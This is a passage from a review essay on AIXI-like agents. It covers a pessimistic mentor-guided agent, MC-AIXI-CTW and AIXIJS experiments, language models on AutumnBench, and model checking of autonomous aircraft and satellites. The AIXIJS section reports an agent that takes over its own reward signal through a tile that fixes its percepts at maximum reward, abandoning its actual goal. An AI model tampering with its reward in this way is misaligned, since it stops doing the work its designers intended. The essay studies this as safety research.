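Mentee's guarantee covers its exploration only. Between requests, it acts on its best guess, and if it generalises badly, it may walk into a trap that it doesn't recognise. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, deal with this by making the agent plan for the worst. Their agent ranks its world models by weight and keeps the most probable ones until together they hold more than a fraction $\beta$ of the total. It then chooses the policy whose expected return is highest in the worst of those models:

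$$\pi^\beta=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^\beta} V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)$$

Here $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the set of models the agent keeps. With $\beta = 0.95$, the agent in the room opens the door by itself only if the good world has a weight above 0.95. At any lower weight, the bad world is in the set, and the worst case behind the door is 0. A Bayes-optimal agent would open the door at any weight above 0.5.

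Such an agent would explore very little, so it also has a mentor. At each step, it samples a world model and a model of the mentor, and calculates the value the sampled mentor would achieve in the sampled world. If that value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the agent asks the mentor for help. Suppose the agent in the room is sure the mentor would open the door, and draws the margin uniformly between 0 and 2. It samples the good world with probability 0.3, and the mentor's advantage of 0.5 exceeds the margin with probability 1/4, so it asks on 7.5% of steps. If the mentor then refuses to open the door, the agent learns that it was wrong about the mentor and asks less often.

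Cohen and Hutter prove that, if real rewards stay above some positive minimum, this agent too eventually does at least as well as its mentor and its requests fade away. They also prove that, for any event that is simple enough in a defined sense, the designers can choose the set of world models and then set $\beta$ high enough that, with a probability as close to 1 as they like, the agent never causes the event for the first time. Either the mentor causes it first or it never happens. The designers don't have to be able to specify the event. This safety result covers the agent's whole life, whatever it learns, so it comes closer than any guarantee about reward to the kind of proof that Muehlhauser and Hibbard found missing.

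The proof still concerns an agent that nobody can build in its general form, because the calculations are intractable. The approach also moves much of the risk to the mentor, since if the mentor does something dangerous, the agent does it too. Cohen and Hutter answer that one can often trust a mentor not to cause a disaster by accident, even one too complicated for the mentor to recognise and prevent. This is more plausible for a pilot flying in familiar conditions than for someone attempting a task that no person has done before.

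Cohen and colleagues knew of no formal guarantee stronger than matching a mentor's performance, except those that doom the agent to destruction or incapacity. They compare the mentor to parents, who try to arrange a child's surroundings so that mistakes are survivable: "Breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not."

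## Experiments with computable versions and current systems

Several researchers have built agents based on AIXI that a computer can run. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) presented one and described it as the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI. Later papers call it MC-AIXI-CTW, after the Monte Carlo search it uses for planning and the context-tree weighting it uses for learning.

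### A mixture small enough to compute

Unlike AIXI, MC-AIXI-CTW considers only environments with a limited memory. It writes its history as a string of bits, and each of its hypotheses predicts the next bit from the few bits before it. Each hypothesis is a tree that specifies how many of those earlier bits to use. One tree in the paper uses only the latest bit if that bit is 1, and the latest two bits if it is 0. After the string 1110, this tree gives a probability of 0.3 that the next bit is 1. Bigger trees start with lower weights, much as longer programs do in AIXI.

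The agent learns the probabilities by counting. If a context has been followed by a 1 three times and by a 0 once, the agent estimates the probability that the next bit is a 1 as (3 + ½)/(4 + 1), or 0.7.

There are 458,330 trees that look back at most five bits, and the experiments allowed for between 32 and 96 bits, so no computer could list all the hypotheses. Context-tree weighting, a prediction method from 1995, computes their exact weighted average without listing them. For each context $c$, which is a string of recent bits, it calculates

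$$P_c = \tfrac12 K_c + \tfrac12 P_{0c}\,P_{1c}$$

Here $K_c$ is the probability that simple counting gives to all the bits that have followed $c$ so far. $P_{0c}$ and $P_{1c}$ are the corresponding mixtures for the two contexts that reach one bit further back. The mixture gives half its weight to the hypothesis that the agent needs to remember only $c$, and half to hypotheses with a longer memory. When $c$ has the maximum length, only the counting term remains. The computation for each new bit grows only linearly with the length of the memory.

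Suppose the memory is at most one bit, and after an initial 1 the agent sees 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. The tree with no memory uses only the counts of 0s and 1s, four of each, and gives the sequence a probability of about 0.0011. The tree with one bit of memory predicts each bit from the one before it. Since 0 always follows 1 and 1 always follows 0, it gives the sequence a probability of about 0.075. The two trees started with equal weights, so after these eight bits the odds are 70 to 1 in favour of the tree with memory.

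The agent keeps a separate set of trees for each bit of the percept. Actions are part of the context, but the trees do not predict them.

### Planning with sampled futures

Exact planning would require the agent to examine every possible future. In one of the test tasks, a 4-by-4 grid, each step has four actions and two possible rewards, and every observation is the same. Looking 12 steps ahead would mean comparing $8^{12}$ futures, or about 69 billion, so MC-AIXI-CTW samples 500 instead.

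Each sample follows a path through a search tree, with percepts drawn from the learned mixture. The search favours actions with a high average reward so far and actions it has tried only a few times. When it reaches a new point in the tree, it plays random actions until the horizon, then updates the averages along the path. As the number of samples grows, these averages approach the values that exact planning would give.

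The search also updates the mixture along each imagined future, so it can in principle find that an experiment is worth making, but only if the information leads to more reward within the horizon, which was between 2 and 12 steps in these tests. Veness and colleagues therefore made the agent take random actions too, with a probability that falls slowly. In a maze where a simulated mouse looks for cheese, this probability starts at 0.999 and falls by 0.01% per step. The agent needed 2,500 steps to learn to play almost optimally there, and about 88% of those actions would have been random. The agent learns its world model by exploring, as Muehlhauser and Hibbard said AIXI-like agents must. However, most of its exploration came from a rule that its designers added, because planning exploration the way AIXI does took too much computation.

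### Nine small tasks

After each learning period, Veness and colleagues turned off the random actions and measured the agent's average reward over 5,000 steps. The table gives the resources the agent needed for optimal or nearly optimal play on eight tasks.

| Task | Steps of experience | Sampled futures per decision | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.50 |
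| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1.12 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 3.97 |
| 4-by-4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 0.60 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.06 |

A decision took between 0.1 and 12.6 seconds on a workstation of the time. In Kuhn poker, which uses a three-card deck, the agent needed five million steps to reach the best possible average against its test opponent, 1/18 (about 0.056).

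In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent plays at random, except that after winning with rock it always plays rock again. The best strategy is to keep playing scissors until the opponent wins with rock, then play paper. Against a random opponent, scissors breaks even on average and loses to rock one time in three. The strategy therefore yields an average of one certain win for every three ordinary rounds, or 0.25 per round, which is what the agent scored.

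Veness and colleagues also tried a simpler planner that used the same model and number of samples but built no search tree. It scored 0.20 in rock-paper-scissors and did almost as well as the full agent on six other tasks. In the extended tiger task, the agent has to listen for a tiger behind one of two doors while sitting down, and then stand up before it can open the other door. The simpler planner scored −0.97 on this task, compared with 3.97 for the full agent. Veness and colleagues suspect that for most of their tasks an accurate model mattered more than planning several steps ahead.

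MC-AIXI-CTW did at least as well as two earlier learning agents, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on every task they could run. U-Tree had no public reference version, so the comparison depends partly on how well Veness and colleagues built and tuned their own version.

The ninth task was a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{60}$ possible states. The agent could detect the walls around it, any ghost or food in a straight line of sight, and the smell of food up to four squares away. It had no map of the 17-by-17 maze. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run away from ghosts, and its score kept rising with more experience and more search. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. Veness and colleagues count this as something it had yet to learn, but their list of rewards includes nothing for catching a ghost.

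None of the nine tasks contains a trap, since either a new game begins when one ends or the agent can walk back to where it was. We therefore can't infer from the results how such an agent would behave where a random action could ruin it. That risk would be serious because this design includes random actions.

### What the designer still fixes

The Pac-Man agent remembers 96 bits, and each step uses 26, so its predictions depend on fewer than four steps of its past. It also plans only four steps ahead. Veness and colleagues report that it sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in view, which is about what one would expect given its short memory.

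More experience can't remove this limit. Suppose a lever gives a reward on every hundredth pull, and each step takes three bits to record. An agent with 96 bits of memory can look back about 32 pulls. It could learn that the lever never gives a reward within 32 pulls of the last one. The remaining pulls would all look the same to it, so it would give each about a 1.5% chance of a reward. AIXI's model class includes a program that counts to 100, so AIXI could predict exactly when the reward comes.

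Veness and colleagues prove that their mixture's total expected error grows only logarithmically if the environment follows fixed rules and depends on a short enough stretch of the past. They expect the agent to do badly in other environments, and say it would be unrealistic to expect it to cope with real images or sound.

The agent therefore falls between the parametric and universal cases. Its designers choose how to encode the percepts, how long the memory is and how far ahead to plan, and they chose different settings for different tasks. Within those limits, the agent learns which parts of the past matter, which is much more than filling in the missing probabilities in a diagram. But the designers still know in advance that the learned model can never depend on anything older than 96 bits.

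### Gridworlds and a source of noise

In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) wrote versions of AIXI and several of its relatives that run in a web browser. As far as he knew, his experiments were the first to compare these agents in non-trivial settings. His main test world is a maze on a 10-by-10 grid, where a single dispenser gives a reward with probability 0.75.

He gave the agents one of two model classes. In the first, the hypotheses differ only in where the dispenser is, so the agent starts out knowing nearly everything. In the second, the agent has separate beliefs about whether each tile is a wall, an empty space or a dispenser. An AIXI-like agent with the first class stops exploring when it finds the dispenser, because it knows there is only one. With the second class, it learns nothing about the other tiles from finding a dispenser, so it keeps looking for more and collects less reward on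 average. Both agents maximise expected reward in the same maze, but the designer's choice of class determines when they stop exploring.

Aslanides also compared three agents that ignore reward and seek knowledge. Two are entropy-seeking: they prefer percepts that are hard to predict using their own mixture. The third seeks information gain, like the knowledge-seeking agent of Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter. In a world with a source of noise, the two entropy-seekers stayed with the noise and did not explore, while the third agent explored normally.

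For example, suppose 50 tiles are equally likely to hold the dispenser, and the noise source works like a fair coin. Stepping onto one of the tiles produces a reward with probability 0.02 × 0.75, or 0.015, so the percept has an entropy of only 0.11 bits. Each coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. An entropy-seeker that looks one step ahead therefore prefers the coin, and keeps preferring it because the coin never becomes more predictable. Stepping onto the tile yields about 0.10 bits of information gain, because the hypotheses assign different probabilities to a reward there, while flipping a coin known to be fair yields none.

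In the ordinary maze, with the first model class, the entropy-seekers collected more reward than the AIXI-like agent, although they weren't designed to maximize it. Aslanides had no good hypothesis for this. An agent that planned exactly would have the highest expected reward averaged over its model class, so the cause may be the approximate search, the limited horizon or this particular maze. With very few samples, the search failed so badly that even an agent that Aslanides gave the true environment never found the dispenser.

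Thompson sampling was slow. It never found the dispenser before step 50 in any of 50 runs, because it kept committing to searches in the wrong place. It still did better than Q-learning with random exploration, a standard model-free method.

Another agent acts as if the simplest environment it hasn't ruled out is the true one. It did well in a deterministic maze where one of the simplest hypotheses was true, but failed when the reward dispenser was random. A dispenser that gives a reward 75% of the time can give nothing for any number of steps, so an agent that drops a hypothesis only when it is strictly refuted may keep a false one forever.

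Aslanides also added a tile that lets the agent change its own percepts so that they always give the maximum reward. The AIXI-like agent searched for the dispenser until this tile came within its planning horizon of six steps. It then went straight to the tile and stopped seeking the dispenser. Muehlhauser and Hibbard had used mathematical arguments about agents that take over their own reward signal. The experiment showed the same behavior in an agent that runs in a browser with a small model class and an approximate planner.

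### AIQI without a planner

Kim and Lee built a computable version of AIQI, their model-free agent, by using context trees to predict returns instead of percepts. They compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on three of the earlier tasks: biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4-by-4 grid.

MC-AIXI-CTW learns for 5,000 steps and samples 40 futures per decision on the grid and 200 in the other two tasks. AIQI's version samples none, but it learns for 100,000 steps. On the grid, its predictions are also simpler in one respect, because it only has to choose among 13 possible returns, one for each total that 12 rewards of 0 or 1 can produce.

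AIQI's optimality theorem doesn't apply to these runs, because it requires more predictors taking turns than there are rewards in each return, and Kim and Lee set the two numbers equal in all three tasks. The experiments therefore test only whether the basic idea works in small tasks.

### Language models in unfamiliar worlds

The 2014 description of current systems doesn't fit a language model that has to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability directly, using a protocol called WorldTest and a set of tasks called AutumnBench.

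AutumnBench has 43 small grid worlds, most of them 16 by 16 squares, including simple arcade games, growing plants and the strategy game Nim. In the first phase, the participant explores a world for as long as it likes. It gets no reward, and it can reset the world to its starting state. It knows what kind of test will follow, but not the details. The second phase is one of three tests, which makes 129 problems across the 43 worlds. The participant has to pick the missing part of a picture from six options, notice when a rule of the world has changed, or bring part of the grid into a given arrangement. The scoring depends only on what the participant does, so it works whether or not anyone could extract a world model from the system.

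This set-up leaves out the main difficulty in the theory of exploration. In the first phase of AutumnBench, experimenting doesn't reduce the system's reward, and the reset button undoes any mistake. A perfect score would show that a system can learn these worlds under those conditions, but not that it would explore enough when exploring means losing reward, or carefully enough when mistakes are permanent. Nor would it show that the system's predictions converge in a broad class of environments, because the test has only 43 worlds and each exploration is finite. A high score also isn't evidence of safety, because a system that predicts and controls its surroundings well could use that ability to cause harm.

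Warrier and colleagues first tested five models: o3, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Each model received the grid as text, along with its full history of actions and observations, and had one attempt at each problem. The best, o3, scored 27.5%. Claude Opus 4.6, a later model they tested with the same prompts, scored 39.9%. It got 55.8% on planning, 19.8% on detecting changes and 44.2% on the missing pictures, where guessing among the six options would give about 17%. The improvement from o3 to Opus 4.6 suggests that any such score will soon be out of date.

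The human score was 90.2%. Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people online, collected 20 attempts at each problem and used the 80th-percentile score rather than the average, because they thought many low scores reflected a lack of effort. On a problem that people either solve or fail, this method gives full marks even if only five of the 20 succeed. The models' scores weren't adjusted in this way. The gap between 39.9% and 90.2% is large enough that some of it is probably real, but it would be smaller with average human scores.

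People and models also explored differently. People used about 12.5% of their actions to reset the world and about 12.5% to wait and watch. Each of the five original models spent less than 7% on the two together, and Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people often repeated much of what they had just done, which is a sensible way to check whether the same actions have the same effects. The models did this much less. Warrier and colleagues think people were using resets to test hypotheses, but acknowledge that their data show only an association.

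Exploring more widely doesn't guarantee a better world model. Each world runs on a program made up of rules, so the researchers could count how many a participant had triggered. People triggered 92.5% of the rules on average, Claude 4 Sonnet 82.5% and o3 78.4%. Within four of the five models, scores were significantly higher in worlds where the model had triggered more rules. But o3 scored higher overall than Claude 4 Sonnet, although it had triggered fewer. The models also often kept to the rules they had inferred while exploring, even when they recognised that the test contradicted those rules.

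Warrier and colleagues also tested a program that had the true rules of every world, so it didn't need to explore. It still did significantly worse than people on all three kinds of test. It could simulate what would happen next, but it also had to infer what it couldn't see and find long sequences of actions that led to the goal.

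## Case studies in model checking particular autonomous systems

For their claim about verification, Muehlhauser and Hibbard cited *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013), which had appeared in the same magazine a year earlier. *Verifying autonomous systems* describes how to prove properties of machines that decide for themselves what to do, such as rescue robots, satellites and unmanned aircraft. It uses model checking, in which a computer explores every possible run of a program to test whether a stated property always holds.

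### A small decision-maker on top

A robot's motors and sensors can be in far too many states to check them all. Fisher, Dennis and Webster therefore divide the machine into three layers and analyse each one differently. The bottom layer is the hardware, which engineers test in the real world. The middle layer is control software, such as an autopilot, which handles continuous quantities like speed and heading. Engineers study it with mathematics and simulation. The top layer is a small program called an agent, which makes the main decisions, such as where to fly, and is the only layer that goes through the model checker.

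The agent rarely sees exact numbers. The control software may measure the fuel pressure in a thruster to one decimal place, but the agent learns only whether the thruster is broken. A few yes-or-no facts have only finitely many combinations, so a computer can check them all.

Programmers write the agent in terms of beliefs, goals and plans. Its beliefs are its stored information about the world, which may be wrong. Its goals are the things it should bring about, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. A plan lists the actions to take given a certain goal and certain beliefs. In the article's example, an agent has the goal of eating and believes that it has money but no food. Its plan is to go to the shop, buy food, go home, eat, and then add the belief that it has eaten.

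These words are metaphors, as Webster, Cameron and colleagues point out in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*. A belief here is an entry in a database. This style of programming lets an engineer look up which beliefs and goals led to a decision, which is much harder with a neural network.

### Every run, whatever the sensors report

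Dennis's later overview, also titled *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. An agent has two plans: stop if it believes there is an obstacle, and follow the path if it believes there is a path. The aim is to prove that if the agent believes there is an obstacle, it will try to stop. The sensors can report an obstacle, a path, both or neither, so there are four cases. When they report both, both plans apply, and if the programmer has given path-following the higher priority, the agent drives on and the check fails. Dennis describes mistakes of this kind, where several things happen at once, as typical of those model checking finds.

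For larger agents, the researchers use Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF). It extends Java PathFinder, a checker from NASA's Ames Research Center that runs a Java program on a special virtual machine. Whenever the program could continue in more than one way, the checker tries each one. AJPF can also test statements about an agent's beliefs, goals, intentions and actions. It works on the agent's actual code, so nobody has to build a simplified model of the agent first. If a run violates a statement being tested, AJPF stops and shows how the agent got there.

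During the check, a random generator replaces the world and sends the agent sensor reports. AJPF follows every combination of reports the generator could send. The generator contains no physics, so an obstacle can appear, vanish and reappear whatever the agent does. If a property passes this check, it holds for any sequence of reports, including many that the real world would never produce.

### A robot, a satellite and an aircraft

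The first of the article's three cases is a robot that searches collapsed buildings for survivors. Fisher, Dennis and Webster proved that if the robot believes it can leave the area, it believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. The robot's beliefs may be wrong, for instance if its sensors miss a person under the rubble.

In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) give the robot's program for a 3-by-3 grid and prove that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it will eventually believe that it has been in each of the nine squares. The program adds the belief that the robot is in a new square just before it sends the command to move there, so the property would hold even if the robot's motors didn't work.

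To show that the robot really finds the person, Dennis and colleagues assume that the sensors detect a person exactly when the robot is in the same square, that the robot is always in the square where it believes it is, and that the person stays still. A separate theorem prover then derives the conclusion. If the person can move, the proof fails, because the robot and the person may never be in the same square at the same time.

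The satellite has to follow a particular path around the Earth. Fisher, Dennis and Webster proved that if it believes it is off this path, it will eventually form an intention to return. Nobody can prove that it will always stay on the path, since fuel venting from a broken line can knock it off course. Whether it notices that it has left the path depends on its sensors, and whether it gets back depends on its thrusters. They also checked a version in which some thruster faults cannot be repaired. In that version, the satellite eventually either settles permanently on the belief that it is on its path, or believes that it has told ground control about the problem.

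In a case study of an unmanned aircraft, three of Britain's Rules of the Air were translated into logic. One rule requires two aircraft approaching each other head-on to both turn right. In the logical version, if the agent believes something is approaching head-on, it believes its own direction is to the right. Another rule requires aircraft near an aerodrome to make all turns to the left unless told otherwise. Taken literally, the two formulas contradict each other if an aircraft meets another head-on during a routine turn near an aerodrome. Fisher, Dennis and Webster mention that verification can expose inconsistencies in the rules themselves.

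### Twenty-three properties of one aircraft

Webster and colleagues extended the aircraft example with an agent called the Executive, which flies a simulated aircraft through eleven phases, from waiting at the departure ramp to taxiing at the destination. It regularly requests updates from seven subsystems, including the fuel gauge, the route planner and the sensor that detects other aircraft. The study lists 23 properties, some from the Rules of the Air and others from interviews with experts about what a competent pilot does, such as checking the fuel before taxiing.

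The number 23 makes the study sound broader than it is. Three requirements about avoiding collisions have the same formula: if the Executive believes there is an intruder aircraft, it will eventually believe that it has switched to its emergency-avoidance phase. One of these is the rule about turning right, but the formula doesn't mention a direction. The route planner has to work out the turn, and Webster and colleagues assume that it does so correctly, that the sensors are accurate, and that the flight controls work. The formula also sets no deadline, so an agent that switched phase too late to avoid the collision would still satisfy it.

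Another rule forbids flying within 500 feet of another aircraft. To check actual distances, Webster and colleagues had to replace the random reports with a simple model of flight, in which one intruder approaches head-on at the same height. They varied the range of the aircraft's sensor from 5,096 to 6,096 metres (about 16,700 to 20,000 feet) in one-metre steps. In all 1,001 cases, the two aircraft stayed more than 500 feet apart.

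With the longest sensor range, the smallest separation in this model was 1,129 feet. A detailed flight simulator gave only 820 feet for the same manoeuvre, partly because the simple model let the aircraft change heading instantly. After Webster and colleagues added a realistic turning rate, the model gave 929 feet. This still overestimated the separation by 109 feet, but the rule passed again.

They point out that a more realistic model can make a check less general. If the sensor reports only whether an intruder is approaching, the checker can try both answers and so cover everything the agent might do in response. In a detailed model, an intruder might never approach head-on, so the checker would never test how the agent reacts to one that does.

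### A bug in the fuel readings

One of the 23 properties, that the Executive eventually deletes any belief it has about its fuel level, failed at first. Without this deletion, the Executive could hold two different beliefs about its fuel level at once, and might approve a route for which it didn't have enough fuel.

AJPF found a violation after 5 minutes and 41 seconds, having explored only 28 states. The failing run ended with the aircraft parked at Sumburgh airport, still holding a belief that it had 200 litres of fuel. Webster and colleagues read the code and found that the Executive received a fuel reading at three points in each flight but deleted only two of the readings. It should also have deleted the one at the start of the mission, after using it to plan its taxi route.

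They fixed the bug by adding one instruction and ran the check again. It passed after exploring 365 states in just under two hours. This took longer than the failed check because AJPF can stop at the first bad run, but must check every run before it can report success. Earlier tests in the flight simulator had missed the bug because the aircraft always carried enough fuel for the flight.

Failed proofs also exposed bugs in the satellite's program. If the satellite received an order to move elsewhere while recovering from a broken fuel line, it could try to go to two places at once. Dennis and colleagues also had to add plans for reports that arrived in an awkward sequence, such as one that a thruster had broken again just after the satellite had repaired it. They had already tested the program in simulation and on physical hardware, so model checking found problems that testing had missed.

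### Correct choices and accurate beliefs

What do these proofs guarantee? Fisher, Dennis and Webster put it carefully: the agent never deliberately chooses an option that it believes will lead to a bad situation. Dennis and colleagues show how this differs from an ordinary safety proof:

$$\Box\,\neg\,\text{bad} \qquad\text{becomes}\qquad \Box\,B\,\neg\,\text{bad}$$

The box means "at all times" and $B$ means "the agent believes". The formula on the left means that nothing bad ever happens, while the one on the right means that the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening. An aircraft whose detection sensor has failed could fly into another aircraft without violating the formula on the right.

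Fisher, Dennis and Webster therefore separate whether the agent makes only correct choices, given what it believes, from how accurate and reliable its beliefs are. Their article deals only with the agent's choices and leaves the accuracy of its beliefs to a separate analysis.

They defend this partly on practical grounds, since no model of the real world is perfect. They also compare the agent to a person. We usually say that someone acted safely if they considered everything they knew and competently chose the safest option they could see. When regulators certify an aircraft, they generally assume that the pilot will try to keep it safe. Engineers can inspect an agent's program, so they can prove that the agent tries to act safely.

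This is an advantage over a human pilot, whose intentions nobody can check line by line. But a proof about an agent's choices can't replace the eyesight tests and flying exams that regulators also require of pilots, which help to show that a pilot's beliefs about the surroundings will be accurate.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster write that their article does not consider planning and learning in detail, although they count both as important parts of truly autonomous behaviour. They would like to check that an agent's new plans don't break any important property. Gordon had already done something similar for agents that adapt finite-state plans.

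### Cost and scale

The table shows the sizes of some successful checks. The cruise control example comes from Dennis's overview. The property checked is roughly that, once the car has believed it is safe to accelerate, it will always later believe either that it is safe or that it is braking.

| Property | What the checker allowed | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite reaches its position | No faults | 33 | 10 s |
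| Satellite reaches its position despite faults | Repairable faults in one thruster | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| Satellite reaches its position or believes a thruster is broken | Faults in three thrusters | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| Cruise control is safe or braking | Any combination of four reports | 4,906 | 32 min 17 s |
| Cruise control is safe or braking | Only what a careful driver would do | 1,677 | 8 min 22 s |
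| Aircraft deletes its fuel readings | Reports from its subsystems | 365 | 1 h 58 min 46 s |

Every additional yes-or-no report doubles the number of combinations at each step. Dennis and colleagues wanted to prove that the satellite would reach its position if all its thruster faults were repairable. They managed this for one thruster, but adding the conditions for the other two made the check too large to set up in a reasonable time. Running time also depends on the time per state, which was about 20 seconds in the fuel check and about 0.3 seconds in the largest satellite check. These were different programs, and Dennis and colleagues explain that the agent's code takes much longer to compute some states than others.

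Assuming more about the world can make a check smaller. The cruise control receives four reports: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking and whether the driver is accelerating. These can combine in 16 ways. Dennis and her colleagues assumed that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe, which rules out six of the 16. The check then needed about a third as many states and a quarter of the time.

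Real drivers may not be so careful. The group therefore added a monitor, a program that detects violations of the assumptions while the car is running. To test it, they removed the part of the cruise control that overrides a driver who accelerates unsafely. The changed program still passed the check that assumed a careful driver, but it was no longer correct for all drivers. In a motorway simulation where the driver could accelerate at any time, the monitor raised a warning. Dennis leaves open what should happen after a warning, but suggests handing control to a person or switching to a fail-safe mode.

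AJPF also can't express some important properties, such as time limits. Dennis's group used a different checker and a simplified version of the agent to show that a car could join a convoy of self-driving vehicles within a certain time. They then proved that they could combine the two sets of results.

In the 2014 interview *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Muehlhauser asked Fisher how well the approach would scale. Fisher replied that an agent's high-level rules stay fairly easy to read as their number grows, but that the methods for proving things about them don't scale so well. He said verification takes a lot of resources and will probably be infeasible for very large agents, so the aim is to keep the agent as small as possible. He hoped that a logical language would need only 1,000 rules, or even 100, where another kind of system might need 100,000 nodes.

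At that time, Fisher's group could verify either an agent's beliefs and intentions or the probabilities of events, and was still working on verifying both together. His example of verifying both was a proof that, when a robot is asked something, there is at least an 80% chance that within 30 seconds it will believe it has been asked and intend to reply.

Muehlhauser also asked whether, several decades from now, a logical agent could still be in charge of systems that approach human-like general reasoning. Fisher thought it could, though the agent would probably become more complex. In his group's designs, separate modules do the planning, and the agent chooses among the plans they offer. This might let engineers verify the agent even if the modules beneath it learn. But the agent can choose well only if at least one plan is good and the modules describe each plan's consequences accurately.

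### How well the 2014 description fits

Muehlhauser and Hibbard described these techniques as limited to particular systems. This is accurate, since each proof concerns one version of one program. Webster and colleagues had to repeat the fuel check after adding a single instruction. A proof can also cover less than the property it is meant to support. In a later project on a search-and-rescue rover, Dennis's group specified that one of the rover's agents must always choose the location with the strongest heat signal unless the rover needed to recharge, but the AJPF proof covered only certain assumed positions.

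Although these proofs apply only to particular agents, they can cover a very wide range of environments. When the checker tries every combination of reports at every step, the result holds for any sequence of reports in the agent's vocabulary, including sequences that no computer program could generate. AIXI's class of computable environments leaves those sequences out.

Muehlhauser and Hibbard also wrote that the techniques were limited to avoiding unwanted optima in specific utility functions, but this describes the article poorly. The robot, the satellite and the aircraft follow plans rather than maximising a utility function, and the properties that AJPF checks are either true or false. The article comes closest to comparing expected utilities in a proposal for future work. Fisher, Dennis and Webster hoped to verify that an agent never chooses an option it believes is more likely to end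 badly than the alternatives, taking into account how serious each bad outcome would be.

These agents also don't have a full predefined world model, because nobody gives them rules for how the world changes from one moment to the next. Their designers supply the program, the vocabulary for beliefs and the plans. The plans do contain assumptions about the world. For example, the plan for eating works only if the shop sells food.

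### What would change for an AIXI-like agent

An AIXI-like agent also has a fixed program, and if that program is computable, someone could try to model check it, but the number of states makes this difficult. AJPF can finish because different histories often leave an agent with the same beliefs and intentions, and AJPF doesn't need to explore the same state twice. In the successful fuel check, it reached already explored states 261 times.

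The state of an AIXI-like agent includes everything it has learned. An agent that received the cruise control's four binary reports could get any of 16 percepts at each step, and any of about 1.1 trillion sequences of percepts over ten steps. MC-AIXI-CTW, an approximation of AIXI that learns by counting, keeps adding to its counts, so a checker would never run out of new states. A proof would have to use a mathematical argument that covers all histories at once, as the convergence theorems do.

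The vocabulary is a harder problem. The aircraft's designers chose the term "intruder aircraft" and built a sensor that reports one. AIXI's mixture consists of programs that predict percepts, and no part of it is labelled "unsafe". A designer could define danger as a set of percept sequences, such as those in which a crash sensor goes off. The agent would then "believe" that an action is unsafe if its mixture gives such a sequence more than, say, a 1% probability after that action. This works only for dangers that the designer can describe in advance and that show up in the agent's percepts.

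There are also no written plans to inspect, because AIXI works out each action from scratch by maximising expected reward. The designer could add a rule that forbids any action the agent believes is unsafe in this sense, with a default action in case the rule forbids everything else. It would be easy to prove that the agent follows the rule, since the rule is part of its program. Except when it takes the default action, the agent would then never choose an action it believes is unsafe, which is the same guarantee the aircraft has.

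Engineers can measure the accuracy of the aircraft's detection sensor before the first flight. An AIXI-like agent's beliefs depend on what it has tried so far, and on-policy convergence doesn't make them accurate about actions it never takes. Suppose pressing a switch causes an explosion, but the agent gives a total weight of one in a million to the environments that predict this. The agent believes the switch is safe, so the rule allows it to press the switch, and the guarantee still holds when the explosion happens.

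## What verification can show when the world model is learned

The guarantee still held when the agent pressed the explosive switch, because it covered only the agent's beliefs. Engineers would usually rather prove something about the world, such as that a robot will never fall into a pit. How close they can come to such a proof depends on what they know about the world beforehand.

### A ledge above a pit

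A robot has to take three steps along a ledge above a pit it can't climb out of. On each step it may slip and fall in.

If engineers know that the chance of slipping is 0.01 per step, they can calculate that the robot gets across with probability 0.99³ and falls with probability 1 − 0.99³, or about 0.030. A probabilistic model checker does the same kind of calculation for models with far more states. It can prove that the risk of falling is below 5%, but it can't prove that the robot never falls, because that isn't true.

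Now suppose the engineers know that every step has the same chance of slipping, but not what it is. They can estimate it from trials. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a number of independent trials $n$ that is enough to bring the estimate within $\varepsilon$ of the true chance with confidence $1-\delta$:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

A margin of 0.05 at 99% confidence takes 1,060 trials. If the robot slips in 1% of them, the true chance of a slip could be as high as 0.06, and the risk for the whole crossing as high as 1 − 0.94³, or about 0.17. That is nearly six times the earlier figure, although the ledge may be the same. Narrowing the margin to 0.005 takes about 106,000 trials.

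The engineers also have to run the trials. If the chance of slipping is 1%, taking 1,060 steps on the real ledge would destroy about 11 robots, and a single robot would have about a 1 in 42,000 chance of surviving them all. A robot that learns from its own experience can treat a long run of safe steps as evidence that the ledge is safe, but it can't learn anything from its first fall. The engineers therefore need a simulator, a safety rope or a supply of cheap robots, and they have to assume that slipping under those conditions is like slipping on the real ledge.

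An agent with a universal environment class doesn't even know whether the chance of slipping is fixed. Suppose it has crossed the ledge 1,000 times without a fall. Programs can generate both an environment where the ledge is solid and one that behaves identically for 1,000 crossings, after which the ledge collapses. Both give the history so far the same probability, but the risk of falling on the next crossing is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The only upper bound on that risk that holds in every environment consistent with the data is therefore 1. Another 1,000 safe crossings would rule out this collapse, but not one on crossing 2,001.

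The agent has its own estimate of the risk, but that estimate depends on the designer's choice of universal machine. The convergence theorems don't help either, because they allow a finite number of mistakes, and a single mistake is enough to cause the harm here.

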